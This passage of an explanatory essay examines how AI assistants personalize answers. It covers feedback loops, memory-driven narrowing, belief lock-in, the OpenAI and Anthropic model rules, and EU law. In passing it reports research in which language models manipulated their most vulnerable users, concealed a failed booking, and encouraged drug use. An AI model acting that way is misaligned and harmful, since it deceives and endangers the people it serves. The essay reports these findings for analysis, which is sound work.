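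*The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with a different result. Switching people from a chronological to an algorithmic feed moved some of their opinions in a conservative direction, but switching others from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. This was partly because people kept following the new accounts that the algorithm had led them to follow, even after it was turned off. This resembles entrenchment, since the early recommendations had become part of the user's own settings.

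Audits disagree as well. Some use automated accounts that click on whatever the system recommends, and these often end up at partisan or conspiratorial material. Records of real browsing suggest that people mostly reach such material in other ways, such as through other websites. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West) explains the difference with a simulation in which users can decline recommendations. Most of them have little interest in extreme content and skip it, so the system learns to recommend it less, which doesn't happen with an automated account that accepts every recommendation.

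Simulated users also usually lack the friends, other websites and life events that bring real users information from outside the loop. Many simulations run for thousands of steps, while the Facebook experiments lasted three months and began with people who had used the platform for years. If a feed had already shaped someone's habits, three months without it might change little.

The outcomes also differ. Chaney and colleagues' users choose the wrong items while their tastes stay the same, so finding no change in people's political attitudes does not contradict that result. An average can also hide effects on a sensitive minority, as in the experiments where a language model learned to manipulate only its most vulnerable users. The field evidence is good reason to doubt that recommenders usually transform people's opinions, but it is much less informative about whether a system can keep serving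 someone badly because of what it assumed at the start.

Kalimeris and colleagues also ran an experiment on Facebook's video recommender, with about 37,000 users in each group. They chose people who had been shown borderline nudity in more than a quarter of their videos in a week, and for one group they cut the scores of such videos to a tenth. Over three weeks, that group saw less of this content and interacted with videos up to 2 percent more. The system had apparently been showing these people more of it than they wanted. But the experiment did not measure whether their preferences had changed, so it is stronger evidence for the remedy than for the theory.

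### Assistants with memory

A film service offers the same catalogue to everyone, but an assistant can apply one remembered preference to almost any request. In *MemBubble*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how much this narrows the assistant's answers. They paired each of 1,000 preferences from real conversations with an open question from the same category but a different situation. For example, they might pair a user's preference for Python in one kind of cloud program with a question about which programming language to use for something else. They then counted how many of ten answers to each question differed in substance.

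| Information given to the model | Questions on which all ten answers were equivalent |
|---|---|
| The question only | 6% |
| The question and the full conversation history | 9.5% |
| The question and what a memory system retrieved (average of five systems) | 34% |

Across six models, memory systems reduced the entropy of the answers by about 34 percent compared with no memory. Giving the models the full history hardly changed the entropy. The answers therefore seem to narrow largely because of how memory systems select and condense the past. A note such as "prefers Python" may leave out when the preference applied, and the model then applies it everywhere.

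Telling the model to give diverse answers had little effect, and making its word choices more random did not close the gap. Adding unrelated conversations to the history usually helped. In a smaller test, one system lost 1.39 distinct answers per question when its memory held only the conversation with the preference, and 0.54 when it also held up to 100 others. A new user is in the first situation because the assistant has little to remember besides their first few answers.

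Users sometimes want less variety, and someone who works only in Python may prefer it. *MemBubble* also used fixed histories, so it measures only part of the loop. To complete the loop, the user would have to accept the narrower answers and the assistant would have to store that acceptance as new evidence.

Users may also give an assistant less to learn from as they get used to it. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) followed people who used a companion agent for 14 days. Their opening messages became 3.4 percent shorter each day, or about a third shorter over the two weeks, while they rated the agent slightly more helpful. Shorter messages are convenient if the agent has understood the person, but they make it harder to detect a misunderstanding or a change in the person's circumstances.

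Longer trials of personalized assistants are still rare. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot used the same summary of an intake survey every day, another's used a summary of past sessions that grew daily, and the third group's had no information about the user. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on personalization. But the kind of personalization affected how much people disclosed and how receptive they were to advice.

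This design could be adapted to study entrenchment, since it compares a fixed early profile with one that keeps changing. But Akbulut and colleagues studied closeness, reliance, disclosure and regret, not whether the advice became narrower or early mistakes persisted. Five days is also a short time for a person's situation to change, and the intake survey, which took a median of 26 minutes, was much longer than a handful of questions.

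### The Lock-in Hypothesis

The loop can also run through a whole population. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, suggest that language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them with added authority, and then learn from the people they have influenced. A user who hears their own opinion from a model may count it as independent support and become more confident, and the model may then learn from that confidence and pass it on to others.

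Their mathematical version has one model and N − 1 users, all trying to estimate the same quantity. The users never talk to each other, but each keeps making accurate if noisy observations. The number λ₁ is how much the model trusts a user's stated belief, and λ₂ is how much a user trusts the model's, where 1 means as much as one's own. The group is certain to miss the truth if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

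With 100 users, lock-in occurs if both kinds of trust are a little above 0.1. Fresh observations accumulate at a steady rate, while the repeated opinions gain weight exponentially and soon outweigh them. With a single user, the product of the two trusts must exceed 1, so at least one side must trust the other more than itself. That is a demanding condition, but a person who defers to an assistant on an unfamiliar subject might meet it.

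In the model, nobody notices the double counting or corrects for it. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking and knowledge from other sources counteract its effect, and that people tend to trust a group's opinion less as the group grows. They also ran a simulation in which 100 agents, each a small language model, repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarized the agents' own views. On all four topics, the agents converged on a position near one extreme. But they received no new evidence, which is the main thing that might have stopped them from converging.

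For real data, the researchers used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had over a year on a website offering free access to ChatGPT. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured how far apart two random concepts tended to be. They focused on concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

The variety of these concepts fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downward at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer model version. Among the most active 1 percent of users, all six measures of variety declined after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

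Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they do not know why the drops occurred. A new version can differ from the old one in ability, style and willingness to discuss a subject, and any of these could change what people ask. The measure also records topics rather than beliefs, so someone who stops asking about religion makes the messages less varied without becoming more certain of anything. The data therefore do not yet show that lock-in is happening, although the mathematics shows that it is possible.

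Personalization might protect a population from this. In a simulation of writers who share a model, *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) found that variety across the group was three times as high when the model adapted entirely to each writer as when it adapted only to the group. Qiu and colleagues respond to this kind of argument by saying that personalization merely replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. Both can be true, because a population can stay varied while each member is locked in. A developer who measured only the variety across all users would miss the lock-in.

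Varied wording can also hide the problem. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), language models that talked only to each other used a growing vocabulary, but the range of what they discussed shrank. The paper leaves open whether people would supply enough new ideas to prevent this narrowing.

### Loosening an early guess

The simplest remedy is to occasionally try something else. Rashid and colleagues recommended including only a little randomness in the films shown, since too much would waste users' time. The table for the urn shows that this works slowly if the results go into the same tally as everything else. In Jiang and colleagues' model, it does not work with a fixed set of items, because even random recommendations eventually show each item often enough to cause drift. They had more success when new items kept arriving. *MemBubble* suggests that many of an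 assistant's replies will be the same answer in different words, so writing each reply afresh may not provide a steady supply of new items.

It helps more to record what the assistant offered as well as what the user liked. Both styles in the urn succeed every time the assistant tries them, so their success rates are equal even when their raw counts differ. An assistant can correct the counts by dividing each success by the probability of having offered that style. If it has a two-thirds chance of giving a brief reply, a success counts as 1.5 for brevity and 3 for thoroughness, so both styles gain 1 per round on average. Chaney and colleagues found in preliminary tests that similar weighting made recommendations more useful and users less alike. The correction becomes unreliable for styles the assistant rarely tries, because a single approval of a style offered 1 percent of the time counts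 as 100.

Letting old answers fade helps with users who change only if it is combined with random trials. In the urn model, fading alone makes lock-in worse, because each style's share of replies drifts until one style disappears. Two-thirds of users end up with only brief replies and one-third with only thorough ones, although all of them like both. Fading works well alongside random trials. If each new approval cuts the weight of earlier ones by 5 percent and 10 percent of replies are random, half of the original bias is gone after about 100 approvals instead of 3,500. However, the mix of replies keeps changing, and either style's share for a given user would typically be more than 20 percentage points away from an even split.

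Kalimeris and colleagues suggest nearly the opposite: updating the profile more slowly as time passes. In their simulations, this kept recommendations more varied because the system was slower to follow the user toward an extreme. But slow updates also make a wrong first guess last longer. They suit a profile that starts out accurate and might drift, whereas a profile based on five answers starts out inaccurate and needs correcting.

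An assistant can also keep its uncertainty in the profile and let it grow. Suppose it is 90 percent sure that a user wants brief replies, and there is a 5 percent chance each month that the preference switches. After six months without new evidence, it should be only 71 percent sure:

0.5 + (0.9 − 0.5) × (1 − 2 × 0.05)⁶ = 0.71

It then asks again. With the 15 percent error rate used earlier, the result depends heavily on whether the assistant had allowed for change:

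| Chance that the user wants brief replies | Profile left at 90% | Profile faded to 71% |
|---|---|---|
| If the user again says brief | 98% | 93% |
| If the user now says thorough | 61% | 30% |

An assistant that had left its profile at 90 percent would still send brief replies after the user asked for thorough ones. The monthly rate of change has to come from data on real users, and it should differ by subject, because a preference for short replies might last only through a week of deadlines, while religious commitments may last for decades.

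Asking again takes the user's time, so it makes most sense when the user's reactions conflict with the profile, after a major event such as a new job, or before the assistant gives advice that relies on an old answer. As at sign-up, the assistant should hide its current guess until the user has answered. It also has to replace the old entry everywhere. If a correction changes only the current conversation, an old summary in memory can bring the mistake back the next day.

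## What should the answers be allowed to change?

Even when a user's profile is accurate and up to date, it can be unclear which parts of an answer it should change. Suppose two siblings separately ask an assistant whether their father, who recently had a fall, can go on living alone. One puts family duty first and the other puts independence first. Hardly anyone would mind if the replies differed in length, but most people would object if the assistant gave the siblings different odds of another fall. It is harder to say whether the assistant should tell the sibling who values duty to take their father in and the other to arrange daily visits from a nurse.

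In *Personalisation within bounds* (2023; journal version 2024), Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues set out the benefits and risks of fitting language models to individuals. They start by observing that people can legitimately disagree about how a model should talk and about the values behind what it says. Personalization could give users more control and serve people whose views differ from the majority's. It could also make users dependent, reduce them to a category or divide society further. In their three-tier proposal, national and international law sets the outer limits, the organization providing the assistant can add its own, and users adjust whatever remains. The proposal specifies who sets each limit, but the organization still has to work out what to leave to its users.

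### Should advice follow the user's values?

The argument for matching a user's values starts from the fact that the assistant has no neutral alternative. Any recommendation to the siblings has to rank duty against independence. If the assistant doesn't use their ranking, it uses one from its training. The models that Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested usually favored personal autonomy. A uniform assistant therefore imposes the same values on everybody. People already accept value-matching from human advisors. A religious couple may take a marriage problem to a priest because they want advice that starts from their faith.

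But the couple chose the priest and know what the priest believes, while a user may have forgotten the sign-up answer that influences a reply. Advice also affects people who never answered the sign-up questions, such as the father, who has wishes of his own. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) adds two risks for society: that personalized content could create echo chambers, and that the benefits could go mainly to people who are good with technology. The experiments on Facebook feeds give some reason to doubt the first, though they tested what people were shown, not advice they were given.

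Others would let the assistant match a user's style but hold it to one standard of honesty and safety. The father's risk of falling doesn't depend on who asks. With a single standard, a journalist or regulator can also put a question to the assistant and criticize the answer everyone gets, which nobody can do with millions of private profiles. But advice would still contain values, and they would be the same for all users. Style can also affect substance, as it did in the sample replies from ChatGPT's personalities. A defender could reply that developers should correct a biased default for everyone instead of adding profiles. That would help, but any single default is closer to some users' values than to others'.

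An assistant could also show several views and let the user choose. Each sibling would get the best case for taking their father in and the best case for supporting him at home. This needs no value profile, so the assistant avoids guessing wrong and storing sensitive data. Park and colleagues' experiment also gives some reason to think people want to hear a conclusion they might not have reached. Somebody still has to select the views, though, and Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that models tend to leave out traditional ones by default. Showing several views also suits judgments better than facts, because giving equal space to a false claim about falls would mislead both siblings. A tired caregiver may also just want a recommendation.

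These positions conflict less when the assistant treats the parts of a reply separately. It can give both siblings the same estimate of risk, in whatever length and tone each prefers. On the decision, it can begin with the considerations the user has said matter most, say so, and add the strongest case for the other choice. Some disagreement remains, because a user who wants advice entirely from within their faith might find the added case intrusive and could reasonably ask the assistant to leave it out.

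### What OpenAI and Anthropic allow

OpenAI publishes the intended behavior of its models in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that each rule has a level of authority, which determines what can override it:

| Kind of rule | Examples | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rule | Refusing to help make a bomb | Nothing a user or developer writes |
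| User-level default | Truthfulness, objectivity | An explicit instruction |
| Guideline | Tone, style | An explicit instruction or a hint from the context |

Under the April version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. The user's conversation history can have the same effect. The spec requires an explicit instruction to change how truthful or objective the model is, so that the user can see the change.

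In the October 2025 version, OpenAI also promises that personalization in ChatGPT will never override a principle above the guideline level. A sign-up answer about the importance of tradition could therefore affect the examples in a reply about marriage, but not the facts. A user who wanted a one-sided defense of traditional marriage would have to ask for it.

OpenAI revised the document on October 29, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old one and found the basic commitments unchanged and the difference between explicit and implicit overrides still in place. The main addition for personalization is a section on context and memory, which KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes in detail:

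- The model should not treat a one-time request as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one.
- It should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred.
- An inferred preference never outranks an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level.
- When something is unclear or sensitive, or an action would be costly, the model should state its assumption or ask.
- Information from one setting should not leak into another. If a user once mentioned her pregnancy, a draft message to her colleagues must not reveal it.

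The rule about one-time requests addresses the overuse of remembered preferences that *MemBubble* measured. The new version also covers cases where users might, on reflection, want something different from what they ask for. The model may point out that someone could regret an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction that they will change their mind as a decision they have made. In the siblings' case, it could ask whether one of them has considered the strain of full-time care, but it could not quietly decide for them that the strain would be too much.

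Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. The pregnancy example supports this complaint, since almost nobody would want the model to reveal the pregnancy. A case where the user's stated values conflict with a relative's interests would test the rules better.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model can take a political side when a user asks it to but should otherwise approach political questions objectively. Training on people's ratings works against that objectivity. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, a news report on an earlier effort to make ChatGPT less partisan, notes that people tend to prefer replies that match their own politics. A stored political profile would make such replies easier to produce.

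People also disagree somewhat about the standard itself. When OpenAI had members of the public compare replies, they agreed about 80 percent of the time with rankings a model had derived from the Model Spec. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, which include some of the subjects where a single standard matters most.

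Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026 and written mainly for the model. It has Claude take instructions from Anthropic, the "operators" who build products on Claude, and the users of those products. Operators can adjust Claude's defaults within Anthropic's limits, and users can adjust them within the operator's limits, for example by asking for profanity or harsh feedback. Neither can remove any of a short list of absolute prohibitions or get Claude to sincerely assert something it believes is false. Role play and persuasive essays don't count as sincere assertions, so the difference from OpenAI's overridable default of truthfulness is smaller than it first appears.

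By default, Claude is supposed to be fair to people across the political spectrum. It should give accurate and balanced information, make the best case for most viewpoints on request, and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive issues. Operators can change some of this. Both companies' policies come close to matching each user's style while keeping one standard of honesty, and both call for presenting several views on contested questions. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as the documents describe.

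### What European law covers

A question about values can easily become a question about religion or politics. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits processing data that reveal a person's political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs, unless an exception applies. The most relevant exception for an assistant is explicit consent, which must be informed, specific and freely given. If a user has to answer a question about faith before the assistant will work, their consent is probably not freely given.

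The law applies to assistants as it does to any other service that handles personal data in the EU. It can also cover guesses about a user, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data which reveal sensitive information indirectly count as sensitive too. The 32 numbers that VISTA computes from statements about religion and politics would probably qualify, even though no single number reveals a belief, while a bare statement that security matters to the user probably would not. Many values fall between these cases, so it is safer for a developer to treat a general value profile as sensitive.

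Two sets of changes in 2026 bear on these rules, but neither gives developers a general right to build value profiles. The first amended the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, and entered into force on July 27, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that a new Article 4a allows the use of sensitive data, as an exception, to detect and correct bias. A developer might rely on this article to check whether an assistant serves religious users worse than others, which is a different purpose from remembering that a particular user is religious.

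The other set consists of proposed amendments to the GDPR. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes one that would confirm that companies can rely on their "legitimate interests" to develop and operate AI systems, and another that would create an exception for sensitive data that end up in training sets. Neither seems written for a company that deliberately asks users about their beliefs. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the EU's data protection authorities consider the amendment on legitimate interests unnecessary for training because they have already confirmed that companies can rely on those interests.

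Since February 2025, the AI Act has also banned some kinds of manipulation. Article 5 covers any AI system, including an assistant, that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the techniques seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, lead the person to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

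These conditions leave out much of what worried researchers in earlier sections. Williams and colleagues' model deceived a user by hiding a failed booking and talking them out of the trip, but a missed trip may not be significant harm. Encouraging a vulnerable user to take drugs is more likely to qualify. Yet the model chose those users because they seemed gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the law doesn't list gullibility as a vulnerability. Tailoring a message to someone's values is not banned in itself. The July 2026 amendments added two prohibited practices to Article 5, alongside the manipulation ban.

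The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines, comes closest to giving users a right to an unpersonalized answer. Article 27 requires platforms to disclose the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options for changing them. Article 38 requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling.

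On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* reports that OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. The threshold for designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had reported about 159 million, according to Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*.

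It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the recommender rules cover. A ranked list of links or products looks like a recommender system's output, but a paragraph of advice about an elderly father does not, even if a stored profile influenced it. The Act also defines recommender systems in terms of online platforms, but the Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many such questions to be answered only as the Commission begins to supervise the service. The designation applies only to ChatGPT, so a smaller assistant with the same value profile would not have these duties.

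### Seeing, correcting and deleting a profile

The GDPR gives people the right to see their data, correct mistakes in it and, in many cases, have it erased. For these rights to be useful, the profile has to be in words and not only in latent factors. Each entry should also show its date and whether the user said it or the assistant inferred it, because a person may want to keep their own statements and delete the guesses.

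Under the new Model Spec, users should never have to wonder whether they would have received a better answer without personalization, and the model should answer questions about its use of context fully and accurately. It is also not supposed to tell a user that it has deleted something unless it knows that it has. KIberblick suggests testing the model by asking it why it personalized a reply. The test is worth trying, but a language model can give a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it produced the reply. A log of which stored entries the software supplied to the model would be more reliable.

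Switching off a profile doesn't stop all personalization, because the assistant can still adapt to anything in the current conversation. The Center for Democracy and Technology's brief *How Advanced AI Systems Are Personalized* (2025) notes that people reveal details about themselves in their requests even when a system makes no effort to collect them. To see what difference the profile makes, a user needs a new answer to the same question, generated without the profile or the earlier messages.

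Such controls help only people who find them. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, about three-quarters of American Facebook users did not know that the site kept a list of their interests and traits until the survey directed them to it. Facebook had assigned a political leaning to about half of the users surveyed, and 27 percent of those people said it described them poorly. Users may find an assistant's wrong guesses more easily, since they can ask it what it remembers, but a settings page alone is weak protection against them. A short note under the reply, such as "You asked for blunt criticism in March. Change this?", puts the control where the user is most likely to notice a mistake.

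### Five sign-up questions

The design below applies these limits to a general-purpose assistant. Every question has a "no preference" option, and no answer is filled in beforehand.

| Question | What the answer may change | What it may not change | When to ask again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Do you want a short answer first or a full explanation? | Length and order | Safety warnings, or doubts that could affect a decision | When the user repeatedly asks for more or less detail |
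| 2. How blunt should criticism of your work be? | Wording | The verdict and the faults it mentions | When the user objects to the tone |
| 3. Which subjects do you know well? | Technical terms and which basics to skip | The standard of evidence, or any guess about religion or politics | When the user brings up a new subject |
| 4. When you want advice, do you prefer a recommendation or a set of options? | Whether the reply ends with a recommendation | Which option the assistant recommends | Before a decision that is hard to reverse |
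| 5. If a personal decision depends on what matters to you, may the assistant ask about it and remember your answer? | Whether it asks, and how long it keeps the answer | Facts, risks and political information | When such a decision first comes up |

None of these questions asks what the user values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh found that conflicts between values rarely come up in a first message. Asking about values at sign-up would therefore make most people reveal something sensitive for no benefit, so the fifth question asks only for permission. In the EU, the assistant would still need to explain what it will store and why before it keeps an answer that reveals religious or political beliefs.

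Suppose one of the siblings is a nurse who chose short answers, blunt criticism and recommendations. On the fifth question, the nurse allowed the assistant to ask about values but not to remember the answer. Six months later, the nurse asks whether their father should move in with them.

The assistant can use clinical terms and keep the reply short. It still has to mention that a blow to the head is more dangerous if the father takes blood thinners, because it can't omit a safety warning just because the nurse prefers brevity. Since the move would be hard to reverse, it asks whether the nurse wants a recommendation this time or just the options. It then asks what matters most in this decision, and the nurse says that the father should not be alone if he falls again.

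One answer, with the 15 percent error rate from the earlier examples, is not enough for advice with a 90 percent threshold, so the assistant tests it by asking whether the nurse would still favor the move if their father strongly wanted to stay in his own home. If the nurse says yes, the assistant can recommend the move, explain that the recommendation follows from the nurse's concern about his being alone, and give the best case for his staying home with an alarm and daily visits. It should also suggest asking the father. After the conversation, it discards what the nurse said about values but keeps the four other preferences.

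A developer could check the limits by giving the assistant the same requests under opposite profiles. Suppose reviewers compare 200 pairs of replies to medical questions and find that the facts or warnings differ in 20 of them. Language models vary their answers, so some differences would occur anyway. To measure this, the developer also runs each request twice under the same profile and finds differences in 6 pairs. The profiles then account for roughly 14 of the 20, when they should account for none. Changing one sign-up answer at a time would show which answers cause the differences. If the replies stay the same however users answer a question, the developer should remove that question.
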